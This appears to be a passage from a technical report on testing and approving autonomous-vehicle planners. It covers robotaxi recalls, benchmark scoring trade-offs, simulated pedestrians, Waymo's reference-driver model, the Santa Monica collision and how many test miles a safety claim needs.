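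The problem continued after the June update. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* reports eight incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes another case, in which a Waymo tried to pass police cars weaving across a freeway to hold traffic back. California then barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo issued another recall.

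Safety researcher Phil Koopman had already criticised Waymo for issuing quick fixes that did not last. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, he asks whether a switch to end-to-end learning has made faults harder to correct. The idea is reasonable, because a learned network has no single line of code that ranks one hazard above another, but he does not claim to have evidence for it.

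Waymo filed a second recall (26E087) on the same day in November 2026, about police officers who direct traffic by hand. According to TecnoAndroid's account of the filing, an officer at an intersection signalled a Waymo car to stop on 8 May, and the car stopped at the line. Passing traffic then hid the officer and the intersection appeared clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Waymo began updating its cars in mid-September and finished on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

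The most likely cause is a failure to remember the officer's signal, which is a problem with perception and prediction, not with the objective. Software has to estimate the chance that an instruction still applies after the officer disappears from view. A car that drops the instruction as soon as a truck blocks its view is in effect setting that chance to zero. If officers hold traffic for 30 seconds on average, and are equally likely to release it at any moment, the chance that a stop signal still applies after the officer has been hidden for 3 seconds is e^(−3/30), or about 90 percent.

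Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces a report that Waymo filed about what is probably the same crash, which happened in Austin at 8 mph and injured nobody. Waymo's report says the car stopped and then "after cross traffic cleared, proceeded into the intersection", while an officer directed the other driver to enter. It omits the officer's signal to the Waymo. Anyone who read only that report would probably conclude that the car failed to detect the other vehicle or misjudged its speed.

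### Other recalls

Companies have recalled self-driving cars for many reasons other than a bad objective. KTVU's *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes* describes three earlier Waymo recalls. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers flooded roads, and Engadget mentions a Zoox recall over smoke. Another Zoox recall followed a collision in Las Vegas with a car leaving a driveway. The company's software had predicted that the car would keep going, but it stopped.

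| Recall | What happened | Likely cause | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, February 2024 | Two minor collisions after misjudging how a towed vehicle would move | Prediction | High |
| Waymo, mid-2024 | A car hit a utility pole | Low cost assigned to the pole | High |
| Waymo, May 2025 | 16 collisions with gates, chains and other obstacles | Perception or trade-off | Low |
| Zoox, May 2025 | Collision with a car leaving a driveway | Prediction | High |
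| Waymo, May 2026 | Cars slowed for flooded lanes but might not stop | Trade-off | Moderate |
| Zoox, July 2026 | A car drove into an active emergency after failing to identify smoke | Perception | Moderate |

In the flooding case, the car could detect a lane that might be impassable and still "slow but not stop" on faster roads. Since it had detected the hazard, the fault was probably in how the software weighed the danger of continuing against that of stopping in fast traffic. But the software may also have estimated the water's depth wrongly, which would be a perception error.

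The utility pole collision is a rare case in which a company revealed part of its scoring. Waymo reported that its software had assigned the pole a low "damage score", an estimate of how much harm hitting an object would do. The planner was therefore using a wrong estimate for that collision.

### What to do after hitting someone

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her in front of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi braked hard but ended up on top of her. It then pulled over to the side of the road and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m), according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*. Engineers whom Cruise hired to investigate found that the software had mistaken the impact for a collision with the side of the car. It then followed a rule to move out of traffic after such a crash.

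The immediate cause was therefore a perception error, which is fairly certain because the investigators had access to the car's data. The rule was also at fault, because it let the car move before the software had established where the woman was. Clearing a lane reduces delay for other drivers and may prevent a second collision, but that cannot justify driving over someone. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they stay stopped in more situations.

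In a milder case in San Francisco in 2025, an electric scooter rider ran into a Zoox car that had braked to yield, and fell beside it. The car then started moving again to complete its turn. It did not touch the rider a second time, but Zoox recalled its software to stop cars from moving off after contact with a vulnerable road user.

A car can also be wrong to stay still. In November 2025, a teenager in Scottsdale, Arizona, got out of a moving Waymo. The car braked hard, ran over his foot at 4 mph and stayed on it for more than eight minutes, until emergency workers lifted the car off. His foot was not broken. Understanding AI speculates that Waymo may have made its cars less likely to move after seeing what happened at Cruise.

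Moving the car may free someone whose foot is under a wheel but kill someone who is under the body, so a fixed rule cannot handle both cases. Roof cameras have a poor view of either, so the best choice is usually to stay still and have a passenger, or a remote assistant with a suitable camera, look immediately, since eight minutes is far too long to wait.

### Injuries and blockages from stopping

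Understanding AI also examined 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 in which somebody was hurt or an airbag inflated. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 of those the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or a traffic light. Only six of the 48 happened while the Waymo was yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle. Most of the rear-end crashes are therefore poor evidence that the cars are too cautious, because a human driver would have stopped there too.

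When a Waymo did make a mistake, it usually stopped in the wrong place or for too long. In October 2025, a routing error sent a car that was not approved for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane, about 30 m past an entrance ramp. A little over two minutes later, an SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people complained of back pain. The routing error started the incident, but a poor trade-off probably caused the dangerous stop. Continuing slowly to the next exit would almost certainly have been safer, although it would have broken the limit on where the car could drive.

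Another car stopped on a highway ramp when it reached the edge of Waymo's service area in Miami. It blocked the ramp for 45 minutes, and several drivers had to swerve around it. A limit on where the car may drive is a safety measure, but it becomes a hazard if the objective puts staying within that limit ahead of avoiding every other danger.

A car can also stop in the wrong place at a crosswalk. In Palo Alto, a Waymo turning right stopped on the crosswalk to yield to a cyclist who was crossing against a red light. The cyclist ran into the side of the car and suffered minor injuries. According to Understanding AI, the cyclist might have passed safely behind the car if it had kept moving. The software may have predicted the cyclist's path badly, or it may have treated stopping as safe wherever the car was, but the crash report doesn't show which.

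Needless hard braking has also hurt people inside the cars. Besides the 2025 test-driver injuries described earlier, people continued to get hurt at Zoox in 2026, according to TechCrunch sources cited by Engadget. Contractors also said that Zoox's software sometimes shut down and stopped the car suddenly, which is a malfunction and not evidence about the objective. Braking for debris that isn't there begins as a perception error, but the objective determines how probable the debris must be before the software brakes hard.

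That threshold might be set by comparing the injuries hard braking causes with those it prevents. Suppose each hard stop has a 1-in-20,000 chance of injuring a passenger or a driver behind. If the object ahead has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being a person, a thousand hard stops save one person and cause 0.05 injuries on average, so braking is clearly right. If the chance is 1 in a million, a million stops save one person and cause 50 injuries on average. If all the injuries were equally severe, the car should brake hard when the chance of a person being there exceeds 1 in 20,000. Since hitting a person usually does far more harm than a sprained neck, the threshold should be lower than that, but not zero. Below it, the car can still slow gently.

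Stopped cars also delay people who aren't riding in them. Engadget describes a system malfunction in Wuhan, China, that left at least 100 robotaxis stopped in the road, and similar blockages in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Atlanta and San Antonio. The harm is greater when the cars block a fire engine. In August 2023, San Francisco's fire chief said that robotaxis had interfered with her crews more than 50 times that year, for example by blocking their way or driving into emergency scenes. A car that drives into a scene may have failed to recognise it, while one that freezes in front of a fire engine often does so because its design treats stopping as the safe response to anything unfamiliar. Without data on each case, nobody outside the companies can say how many incidents were of each kind.

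### How a fix can cause the opposite error

Waymo's school bus problem came from a feature meant to keep its cars from blocking other vehicles. If the corrected cars stay still whenever they might be near a stopped bus, they may sometimes hold up a vehicle that needs to pass. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cars stop 1,000 times near flashing lights and are blocking an ambulance in 10 of those cases. If they move whenever the software is at least 50 percent sure that they are blocking one, they might clear the way for 8 ambulances and wrongly drive past 20 school buses. Raising the threshold to 90 percent might reduce the number of buses wrongly passed to 2, but leave 5 ambulances blocked instead of 2.

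Changing the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. To reduce both, engineers have to make the software better at telling the situations apart, which takes longer than changing a priority. A company under pressure from a regulator or a school district may choose the quicker change, and should then check for the opposite error before it releases the update. Uber's one-second delay, which was introduced to reduce needless braking, shows how badly such a change can go.

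Regulators cannot easily check for this because they rarely see the objective. In Waymo's filings on school buses and construction zones, the box for "Description of the cause" is blank, and the company explains the cause in a few sentences under the defect. NHTSA asked for much more in its letter about the school buses, including video alongside the car's planned paths and its predictions for other road users, and a brief explanation of each decision that led to a collision or a possible traffic violation. Waymo could be fined up to $27,874 a day for each failure to reply. But companies can ask NHTSA to keep such answers confidential.

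The letter also did not specifically request the scores of the trajectories that the planner rejected. With those scores, an investigator could see how much worse the planner had rated waiting than going, and which term caused the difference. They could then correct the prediction, recalculate the scores and see whether the car would still have gone.

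## Testing the planner before release

Waymo's school bus fault appeared when a new predictor was combined with old priorities, so testing each part separately is not enough. Developers also test the complete planner among other road users. They usually start with recordings, move on to simulation and closed courses, and finish on public roads with a safety driver. At a crosswalk, these tests need to detect both a car that endangers pedestrians and one that waits when it could safely go.

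### Replayed recordings

In the cheapest test, engineers replay recorded traffic to the new software and see what it would have done. They can repeat this after every change and look for moments when the planner chooses a different action from the recorded driver. But recorded traffic can't react to the car's new behavior, so the interaction stops being realistic once the car departs from its recorded path, as *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) notes.

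Suppose that in the running example the recorded driver slowed and the pedestrian walked on. If the new planner holds its speed, the replayed pedestrian walks into the car, although a real one might have stopped. Now suppose the recorded driver held their speed and the pedestrian waited. If the new planner edges forward at 1 m/s, the replayed pedestrian still steps off the kerb at the recorded moment, perhaps in front of the slower car. Neither result shows whether edging forward works. A replay is better evidence about the first half second of a plan, before anyone could have responded to it.

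nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded driving, tests planners in three ways. In the open-loop test, the software proposes a path but the car never follows it. In the two closed-loop tests the car does follow its plans, among either replayed or reactive traffic. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) reports that in a nuPlan competition the most common open-loop scores were between 0.80 and 0.85, while the most common closed-loop scores were between 0.65 and 0.70. Proposing a path that resembles human driving is evidently easier than driving.

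### Simulated people who react

In a closed-loop simulation with reactive traffic, other road users respond to the car, so engineers can see whether an assertive manoeuvre succeeds. The result depends on how they model those road users. In nuPlan's reactive mode, other vehicles use the intelligent driver model, a formula that makes a vehicle speed up or brake according to the one ahead. These vehicles stay in the middle of their lanes and never steer around anything.

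*nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced simulated vehicles that followed a simple formula with vehicles that had learned from recordings. On a set of difficult scenes, the score of a learned planner called Diffusion-Planner rose from 68.8 to 75.7, while a rule-based planner's score fell from 62.3 to 57.5. The learned planner's lead grew by almost 12 points, although neither planner had changed. The rule-based planner used the same formula as the original traffic, which may have made that traffic easy for it.

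Better simulated traffic doesn't always raise a learned planner's score. According to *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026), Hagedorn and colleagues also tried learned traffic and found that the simple formula had made planners look better than they were, some more than others. *CaRL* (2025) reports that Diffusion-Planner scored 90 points in replayed traffic and 83 in simple reactive traffic on another set of scenes. Developers therefore have to compare planners in the same simulated traffic, and they should try more than one kind.

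Pedestrians are harder to simulate than vehicles. *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model* (Wang, Dogar and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the choice of pedestrian model matters. In the CARLA simulator, one car approached a zebra crossing at 30 km/h while one pedestrian stood 2 m from the kerb. The standard CARLA pedestrian walks to a destination with only simple avoidance and does not decide whether to cross. Its replacement, COMMOTIONS, models how people perceive an approaching car, decide whether to cross and start moving. Its behaviour varies between individuals and from one attempt to the next.

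The human-like pedestrian crossed ahead of the car in about 10 percent of runs when the car was 6 seconds away and in nearly all runs when it was 18 seconds away. The standard pedestrian showed no such pattern, and with CARLA's own driving software it often crossed first even at 6 seconds. That software braked suddenly in more than 80 percent of those 6-second runs, but in under 20 percent of runs with the human-like pedestrian at every distance. The standard pedestrian also had several collisions with the cars, while the human-like one had none. With 80 runs for each type of driving software, having no collisions rules out only collision rates above about 4 percent. The comparison does show that the same car can look dangerous or safe depending on which simulated pedestrian is used in the test.

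The researchers then adjusted the distance at which the car begins an emergency stop. They looked for the setting that lost the least time while keeping post-encroachment time at 1.5 seconds or more and braking at 2.5 m/s² or less. They did this once with close calls involving the human-like pedestrian, once with random encounters, and once with an aggressive "jaywalker" that dashes out, freezes or turns back. Finally they tried each setting on the same 100 human-like encounters:

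| Pedestrian used to tune the car | Average post-encroachment time | Shortest | Runs with sudden braking | Average time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original setting) | 2.48 s | 1.05 s | 83% | 0.12 s |
| Human-like, close calls | 4.96 s | 1.80 s | 17% | 0.05 s |
| Human-like, random encounters | 5.32 s | 1.23 s | 11% | 0.04 s |
| Jaywalker | 5.52 s | 1.62 s | 38% | 0.25 s |

Tuning against the jaywalker produced a car that lost five times as much time as one tuned on realistic close calls, and its minimum margin was no better. The comparison favours the close-call method somewhat, because its tuning cases came from the 100 encounters in the final test. The driving software could also do little except brake in an emergency, so the experiment doesn't show how pedestrians would respond to a car that slows early or edges forward. Still, it is plausible that cars become overcautious when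 engineers test them against reckless pedestrians and so tune them as if everyone behaved that way.

The opposite error, simulating pedestrians who always step back when a car approaches, is more dangerous. The most assertive planner will then finish fastest in simulation with no collisions, and engineers may release it among real pedestrians, who don't always step back.

### How realistic are simulated road users?

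The best-known measure of realism comes from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. According to *ECoSim* (2026), a simulator must produce 32 possible futures for each recorded scene, each lasting 8 seconds and covering up to 128 road users. The test then measures how probable the recorded outcome was, based on those futures. For example, if a pedestrian walked at 1.4 m/s and 8 of the 32 simulated pedestrians walked at speeds in the same band, the estimated probability of the real speed is one quarter.

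The test repeats this for several features. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) groups them into how road users move, how they interact, and whether they keep to the road. A weighted average of the results gives a score between 0 and 1. Even a perfect simulator would score below 1, because people act differently in the same situation. The scores below come from that study, from *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026), whose simulator is CNeVA, and from Cornelisse and colleagues.

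| Simulator | Realism score | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|
| SUMO, which uses hand-written rules | 0.653 | 2024 |
| Self-play without human data | 0.68 | Not stated |
| CNeVA | 0.715 | 2025 |
| VBD | 0.720 | 2025 |
| Self-play with a little human data | 0.725 | Not stated |
| SMART-tiny, trained on 52 days of driving | 0.755 | Not stated |
| SMART-R1 | 0.786 | 2025 |

The scoring changes every year, so small differences between versions mean little. The overall score also doesn't show how uneven SMART-R1's performance was. It scored 0.92 for keeping to the road and 0.81 for interaction, but only 0.49 for speed and acceleration, which a planner uses to predict whether a pedestrian is about to stop.

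A high realism score doesn't guarantee sensible behaviour. In the tests by Cornelisse and colleagues, SMART-tiny had the highest realism score but collided more often than their self-play program. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) describes a scene in which faulty measurements made the recorded driver appear to hit the edge of the road. A simulator that avoided the edge scored lower than one that hit it. The researchers found such cases in about 6 percent of the scenes they checked.

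According to *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), the 2025 version of the benchmark measures time to collision only for vehicles. A simulator could therefore get time to collision wrong for every pedestrian without losing points for it, though it might lose some on other features. The recordings also reflect the driving style of whoever drove at the time, so matching them well is weak evidence of how people would respond to a new, more assertive car.

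A more useful check for this purpose is whether simulated pedestrians respond to cars as researchers have seen real ones do. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) compares its pedestrian with ten documented behaviours, including how the chance of crossing changes with the car's speed and time of arrival. It also tests whether the pedestrian adapts to an environment where traffic is slower and drivers yield more. *HABIT* (2025) is simpler: its pedestrians idle on the pavement until the car's position and direction trigger them to cross. This reliably creates encounters, but the pedestrians don't judge whether the gap is safe before they start crossing.

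Developers could also test assertiveness directly by filming how people respond to a car that edges towards an occupied crosswalk at 1 m/s, running the same approach in simulation, and comparing the share of people who wait. If 60 percent wait on the street and 90 percent wait in the simulator, the simulator will make the car look safer and quicker than it is.

### The trade-off inside a benchmark score

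Researchers usually report a planner's performance as a single score that has to combine collisions, progress and comfort. Any such score implies how much of one offsets a change in another, and engineers can find its indifference point as they would for a planner's objective.

NAVSIM is a benchmark that checks a single planned trajectory against replayed traffic. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) gives its original score as

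PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

NC is 0 if the car causes a collision, or ½ if it hits a stationary object, and DAC is 0 if the car leaves the road. A 0 for either can reduce the whole score to zero. *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) lists the other terms: TTC is 1 if the time to collision stays above a threshold and 0 otherwise, C is 1 if acceleration and jerk stay within limits, and EP measures progress from 0 to 1.

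Suppose a car drives dangerously close to a pedestrian and fails the TTC check, but meets the comfort check and makes full progress. The benchmark gives it a score of (0 + 2 + 5) / 12 = 0.58. A car that stops smoothly and makes no progress gets the same score, (5 + 2 + 0) / 12. A car that meets the TTC check but brakes hard enough to fail the comfort check needs at least 40 percent of the possible progress to score as well as the car that drove too close.

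Averaging scores over many scenes allows a worse trade, in which progress offsets crashes. A careful planner that passes every check and makes 80 percent progress scores 0.917 in every scene. A planner that makes full progress but crashes in one scene out of twelve has the same average. That crash rate is more than 160,000 times the illustrative risk budget, though the NAVSIM score was never meant to be used for approving a car for release.

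According to *MORE* (2026), the benchmark measures a car's progress against what a rule-based planner estimates it could safely have achieved, so the penalty for waiting should be small where that planner found no safe way forward. The drawback is that the rule-based planner's level of caution becomes the standard.

NAVSIM's extended score adds checks for traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping, and drops a penalty if the recorded human driver broke the same rule. This prevents false alarms where the map is wrong or the driver had good reason to leave the lane, but it also excuses bad habits. nuPlan's closed-loop score, like NAVSIM's, multiplies a weighted average by penalties for serious failures. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* finds that some measures used with nuPlan reward closeness to the recorded human, so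 a planner can lose points for sensibly waiting when the human went ahead.

Waymo's end-to-end dataset uses human ratings. Xu and colleagues argue that these suit emergencies better than NAVSIM's score, because comfort should matter less when a car has to avoid something. They also show that closeness to the recorded path is a poor substitute for the ratings. One submission had among the smallest average distance errors, at 2.8, but was rated well below most others.

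But the minimum score of 4 applies even to a trajectory that matches one the raters gave 0. Suppose a cautious planner scores 9 in every scene because it brakes unnecessarily but otherwise drives perfectly. A bolder planner that scores 10 in five scenes and 4 in the sixth, where it hits someone, also averages 9. Keeping one bad scene from dominating the average is convenient for ranking research models, but one bad scene should dominate when testing a car that will drive near real pedestrians.

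### Counting conflicts and needless waits

Developers can avoid hiding the trade-off between conflicts and waiting time by reporting them as two separate numbers. The first is how often the car causes a conflict, meaning that it makes someone brake hard, jump back or change course, or passes within one second of a pedestrian. The second is the time lost to needless waiting.

To measure needless waiting in simulation, engineers can rerun each encounter in which the car waited and make it go instead. The wait was needless if the car passes with a comfortable margin and nobody has to react. Wang and colleagues used a related method, comparing each run with an identical one without the pedestrian to find the total time lost to the encounter. Making the car go shows which part of the delay protected someone.

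Here are invented results for three versions of a planner in the same 10,000 encounters:

| Version | Conflicts caused | Needless waiting per encounter |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0.2 s |
| B | 8 | 1.5 s |
| C | 8 | 0.6 s |

Version C is better than B because it wastes less time without causing more conflicts. Choosing between A and C means deciding whether to accept 32 more conflicts with A to save 0.4 seconds per encounter. If engineers had combined conflicts and time into a single score, they would have made that decision without noticing. An update that moves a car from A to B makes it more cautious but no better at detecting when caution is necessary.

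A needless wait isn't always a mistake. If 10 percent of people at a kerb step out, a car that waits for all of them will wait needlessly nine times in ten, but it may be right to wait each time. Engineers can therefore use the measure to compare versions of the planner, but not to judge individual decisions. They should also report both numbers separately for children, older people and groups, since a version with a good average can still frighten slow walkers.

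### Closed courses and safety drivers

On a closed course, engineers can test a real car's sensors and brakes without endangering the public. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo does this. Staff first rehearse with only one road user moving at a time, and mark the point by which the car must brake and a line that nobody else may cross. They use mannequins when a test is too dangerous for people. Engineers then load the sensor recordings into a simulator and change the positions or speeds to create a closer conflict than staff could safely act out.

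Before each launch, Waymo also repeats about 70 scenarios on the track with the software it plans to release, and checks that the simulator predicted at least as many collisions as happened there. These tests are good evidence about braking and detection, such as whether a car edging forward at 1 m/s stops before the crosswalk when a mannequin moves. They can't show whether the edging would lead anyone to wait, because mannequins don't make decisions and the staff have rehearsed what they will do.

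Public roads are the only place to test the planner among strangers who don't know the test plan. A safety driver can prevent most disasters there, but often does so by taking over just when engineers most want to see what the planner would do. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo addressed this problem by simulating what would have happened if the driver had not intervened, and publishing the predicted contacts along with the real ones. The predictions again depend on how the simulated pedestrian or other driver behaves after the moment of takeover.

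Having a safety driver in the car also changes the test. Pedestrians may look for eye contact with the safety driver or assume that person is driving, so a manoeuvre they accept from an occupied car may confuse them when the seat is empty. If engineers judge software by how rarely the safety driver takes over, they will favour behaviour that makes that driver comfortable, which may be more or less cautious than pedestrians would like.

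### Waymo's model of an attentive human

The number of collisions in a test means little without a standard for how many a good driver would have had. Waymo uses a reference driver it calls NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". Kusano and colleagues point out that no real driver meets this description, because everyone sometimes looks away from the road.

The model has two parts. The first sets how long the driver takes to respond, using a straight line fitted to recordings of human drivers who had their eyes on the road:

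response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time

Ramp-up time is how long the surprising event takes to become clear. If the intercept is 0.5 seconds and the slope is 0.7 (both invented values), the model responds after 0.71 seconds to a child who appears within 0.3 seconds, and after 1.9 seconds to a car that drifts out of its lane over 2 seconds. Waymo can make the standard stricter by lowering the intercept, and it sets a stricter standard for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles.

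The second part of the model selects an evasive maneuver. It simulates braking alone, braking while swerving left, and braking while swerving right, then uses whichever ends best. A real driver has to choose without knowing the outcome, so this makes the standard harder to beat. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, the model reduced the risk of serious injury by 84 percent when it replaced the driver responding to someone else's mistake.

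Waymo builds its test scenarios from crash records, recordings of near misses, its own test driving and a systematic list of ways road users can come into conflict. Moving from suburban Phoenix to San Francisco required new scenarios because San Francisco had eight to nine times as many pedestrians, and places with more than 20 of them in view were 50 times as common. Engineers added scenarios in which someone breaks away from a crowd into the car's path, or jumps from the back of a double-parked delivery truck.

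For the launch in San Francisco and central Phoenix, the tests used over 13,000 scenarios, 48 percent of them with a pedestrian or cyclist. Waymo sorted the scenarios into 35 groups and required its software to do at least as well as the model in every group, on both the number of collisions and the number likely to cause serious injury. Kusano and colleagues report that it did, but they don't publish the collision counts, so outsiders can't tell whether it passed easily. They also checked 419 simulated collisions that followed takeovers by safety drivers, found that the scenarios didn't cover 25 percent of them, and added those.

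These tests cover only how the car responds when another road user makes a surprising move. They omit conflicts that the car starts by pushing forward and the risk that another vehicle hits the car after it stops. A planner could pass all 13,000 tests and still drive too aggressively or obstruct traffic.

One result also shows that a collision count alone can mislead. In scenarios with a pedestrian crossing in front of the car, a new version of the software had more simulated collisions than the previous one. Engineers found that the old version had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new one braked earlier and harder. Waymo accepted the new version because it still met the standard and drove more conservatively. The decision was probably right, but a measure of close passes would have supported it better than an engineer's judgement after the fact.

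### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica. According to the camera footage described in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned into a side street, where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite direction. The girl got out of the last one, ran between it and the large SUV ahead, and crossed the Waymo's path. She had minor injuries and walked to the kerb.

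Waymo said its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the child, and that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026). An impact at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph, so if the comparison is right, the car's quick response may have spared her a serious injury.

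If the car and the model human both braked at 8 m/s², the car started braking only about a quarter of a second earlier. The car braked over about 3.2 m and the human over 1.2 m, and a car moving at 17 mph (7.6 m/s) covers the extra 2 m in about that time. A model human that responded that much sooner would have done as well as the car, so the 14 mph figure depends heavily on the response time Waymo gave its model. Education Week (2026) quotes Waymo as calling the model peer-reviewed, which supports the method but does not replace an independent check of this calculation.

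The main objection is that the comparison starts too late. Both the car and the model human are already travelling at 17 mph when the girl appears, and a careful driver might have approached more slowly. It was drop-off time, and NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. By the calculation above, a car approaching at 15 mph would have stopped before reaching her, with the same braking over the same 3.2 m. At 10 mph, even the model human would have stopped.

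Waymo's defenders can reply that the car was already driving 8 mph below the 25 mph limit. Starting both drivers at the same speed also makes sense for comparing how well they respond, which is all Waymo designed the model to test. It is also unclear how slowly the car should go, since a car that crawls past every line of vehicles would block many streets.

That reply justifies the car's braking but not its approach speed. The NTSB places the collision about 40 feet (12 m) past the end of a school zone with a limit of 15 mph, a distance the car would cover in 1.6 seconds at 17 mph. Staying at 15 mph over that distance would have barely delayed the car. The girl came from the car's left and hit it near the right headlight, so she had nearly got across. A car arriving a fraction of a second later might have missed her. A model that tests only reactions will never penalise an objective for approaching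 too fast. A better reference driver would choose its own speed, based on how careful drivers pass that school at that time of day.

NHTSA opened an investigation on 28 January into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near the school, including its intended behaviour around school zones, its adherence to speed limits and its actions after the impact. The NTSB published preliminary findings in March 2026 but had not named a probable cause by September. Waymo and NHTSA had said the girl ran out from behind a tall or double-parked SUV, but according to the NTSB the SUV was waiting in a queue at a stop sign. Children are quite likely to get out of cars queuing beside a school, so the planner had more reason to allow for one there than on an ordinary street.

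### How many encounters are enough?

Even a long test without an injury can't prove that a car meets its risk budget. If each encounter has a probability p of injuring someone, the chance of getting through n independent encounters without an injury is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record:

p ≈ 3 / n

For the illustrative budget of 5 in 10 million, n has to be 3 / 0.0000005, or 6 million encounters. At two encounters per mile, that is 3 million miles. Waymo's fleet drives that far in about five days, but a new company with 20 test cars, each covering 100 miles a day, would need four years. Human drivers have 0.37 crashes that injure pedestrians per million miles, so the company would need about 8 million miles without such a crash to show that its car has fewer.

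A good car can also fail this test by bad luck. A car that exactly meets the budget has a 5 percent chance of completing 3 million miles without an injury, and one that is ten times safer has a 74 percent chance. After a single injury, the distance needed rises to about 4.7 million miles.

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so testing for them takes far more driving. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles when Kalra and Paddock (2016) studied the problem for the RAND Corporation in *Driving to Safety*. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that they match that rate. That is 92 times the distance for the illustrative injury budget, and a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need more than 12 years to cover it. Waymo's cars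 had driven about 275 million miles in total by the summer of 2026, but with many versions of the software, and miles driven by an old version are weaker evidence about a new one. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot show that such cars are safe before the public uses them.

Simulation can supply 6 million encounters, but the result applies only to simulated pedestrians. If one real pedestrian in 100,000 does something dangerous that no simulated pedestrian does, that behaviour alone could exceed the risk budget by a factor of 20, and running more simulations would not reveal it.

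Engineers can run fewer trials if they test only emergencies. Suppose one encounter in 1,000 becomes an emergency in which the car must brake at once. To meet the budget, the car must fail in no more than 5 of every 10,000 emergencies, and 6,000 tests without a failure would be enough to show this. But engineers have to know how often emergencies happen, and the tests have to resemble real ones. Waymo's 13,000 scenarios don't include data on how often such emergencies happen, and Kusano and colleagues don't use the scenarios to estimate a crash rate.

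How often emergencies occur also depends on the planner. If a more assertive version turns 1 in 200 encounters into an emergency, it must fail in no more than 1 in 10,000 emergencies, and showing that would take 30,000 tests. Test results for the old version would not apply to the new one, even if it brakes just as well.

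## Deciding on release and checking the decision against road data

After testing a planner, the developer has to decide whether to release it. Many developers set out their reasons in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

### The parts of a safety case

The claim in a safety case states what the car will do, where, and how safely. The argument breaks that claim into smaller ones and shows why together they are enough. The evidence is the tests, calculations and road data behind each smaller claim. UL 4600, an American standard for self-driving products first published in 2020, lists the topics a safety case has to cover and calls for an independent assessment. It does not set a maximum crash rate, so the company has to choose and defend its own limits.

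Engineers call these limits acceptance criteria. According to *Risk Management Core* (2023), which defines the terms of risk management for automated driving, these criteria determine what counts as an unreasonable level of risk. The paper also notes that a system carries some risk even when it does what its designers specified. A safety case that covers only malfunctions would leave out the risk that a car edging towards a crosswalk at 1 m/s, as designed, might startle someone into stepping back in front of a cyclist.

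*Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) describes a way to decide whether a car passes its scenario tests. Engineers first apply fixed rules, and a car that breaks one fails immediately. If it passes, they estimate how likely and how severe its remaining failures are, and compare the result with the risk they will tolerate. At a crosswalk, a fixed rule could forbid driving onto the half of the road where a pedestrian is walking. A car that broke this rule in one scenario would fail even if it had the best average score of any version, so progress could not offset a crash, although it can in some benchmark scores.

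### A claim about yielding at crosswalks

Suppose a company wants to release a version that edges forward at busy corners. It claims that, on streets with a limit of 25 mph or less, the car yields to pedestrians who have the right of way and meets the illustrative risk budget of 5 injuries in 10 million encounters. To support this, it would need at least the following:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Result that should stop the release |
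|---|---|---|
| The car detects people in time to stop | Track tests and recordings, with separate results for children and wheelchair users | It detects one group too late |
| Its crossing probabilities are accurate in this city | Predictions compared with what people did at each type of crosswalk | 20 percent of people cross when the car predicted 10 percent |
| It does not put pedestrians at more risk to save time | Paired scenarios that differ only in the number of vehicles waiting behind | It passes closer when the queue is longer |
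| It can always stop while edging forward | Track tests on wet and dry roads | It stops with its front on the crosswalk |
| Simulated pedestrians react as real ones do | Filmed encounters repeated in simulation | More people step back on the street than in the simulator |
| The company can detect a mistake and reverse it | A rehearsal with the real fleet | Some cars still run the new version a day later |

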